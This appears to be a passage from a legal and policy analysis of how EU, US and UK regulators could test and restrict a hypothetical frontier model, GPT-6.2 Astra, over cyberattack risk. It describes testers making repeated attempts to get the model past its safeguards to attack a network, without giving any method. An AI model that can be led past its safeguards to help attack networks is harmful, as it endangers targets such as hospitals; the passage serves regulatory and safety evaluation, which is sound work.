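The Commission could start by asking OpenAI for its safeguard tests. If the answers were inadequate, the AI Office could evaluate the version on sale, with its safeguards on. If its testers made 300 independent attempts to get the model to attack a network and all of them failed, they could be 95% confident that their methods worked less than about 1% of the time. A withdrawal would then be very hard to defend as proportionate, even though the result would not prove that the model was safe.

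If the testers often succeeded, the Commission would probably have the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs to require a better safeguard. If no safeguard would work soon enough, it could order OpenAI to withdraw the model. OpenAI would have the right to comment before the decision and could then ask the General Court to annul it.

A US consumer agency with the same evidence might never get that far, because it has no statute written for AI models. The US Commerce Department could act on less evidence than the Commission, as it did in June, because courts have little power to examine the facts behind its export orders. Anthropic's tests of weaker models would have been relevant in an EU court, because the Commission's evidence has to be complete and its restrictions non-discriminatory. A member state that used its own national-security powers might face less scrutiny, because the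 EU treaties leave national security to member states.

In Britain, the institute could warn OpenAI and publish its results, and regulators could tell hospitals to improve their defences, but GPT-6.2 Astra would probably stay on sale. If Parliament gave a regulator power over AI models, *Mott* suggests judges would uphold a restriction based on a reasoned prediction, perhaps even where the Fifth Circuit would reject the same evidence. They would probably also be reluctant to overturn a reasoned decision not to restrict the model.
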